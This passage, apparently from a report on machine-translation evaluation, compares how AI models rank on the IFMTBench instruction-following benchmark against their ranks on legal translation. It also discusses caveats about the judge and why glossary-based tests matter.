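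The order of the leading models changes much more when the task includes detailed instructions. In IFMTBench, a set of 7,344 items, systems must follow a glossary, preserve code and layout, or write in a particular style. Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of the seven on both law and sport, scores highest here with 89.7. Claude Opus 5.5, fourth on law, comes last with 82.8. Spearman's coefficient between the law and instruction rankings is −0.14, so a model's rank on law is almost no help in predicting its rank on instructions.

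IFMTBench uses a different judge from the domain test, so an unknown part of the change comes from the scoring. Following instructions is also a different skill from conveying meaning. A model may translate a sentence correctly and still damage a tag that the publishing software needs. For a manufacturer that supplies a glossary with every manual, a test that includes the glossary in the prompt is more relevant than another test of general translation.
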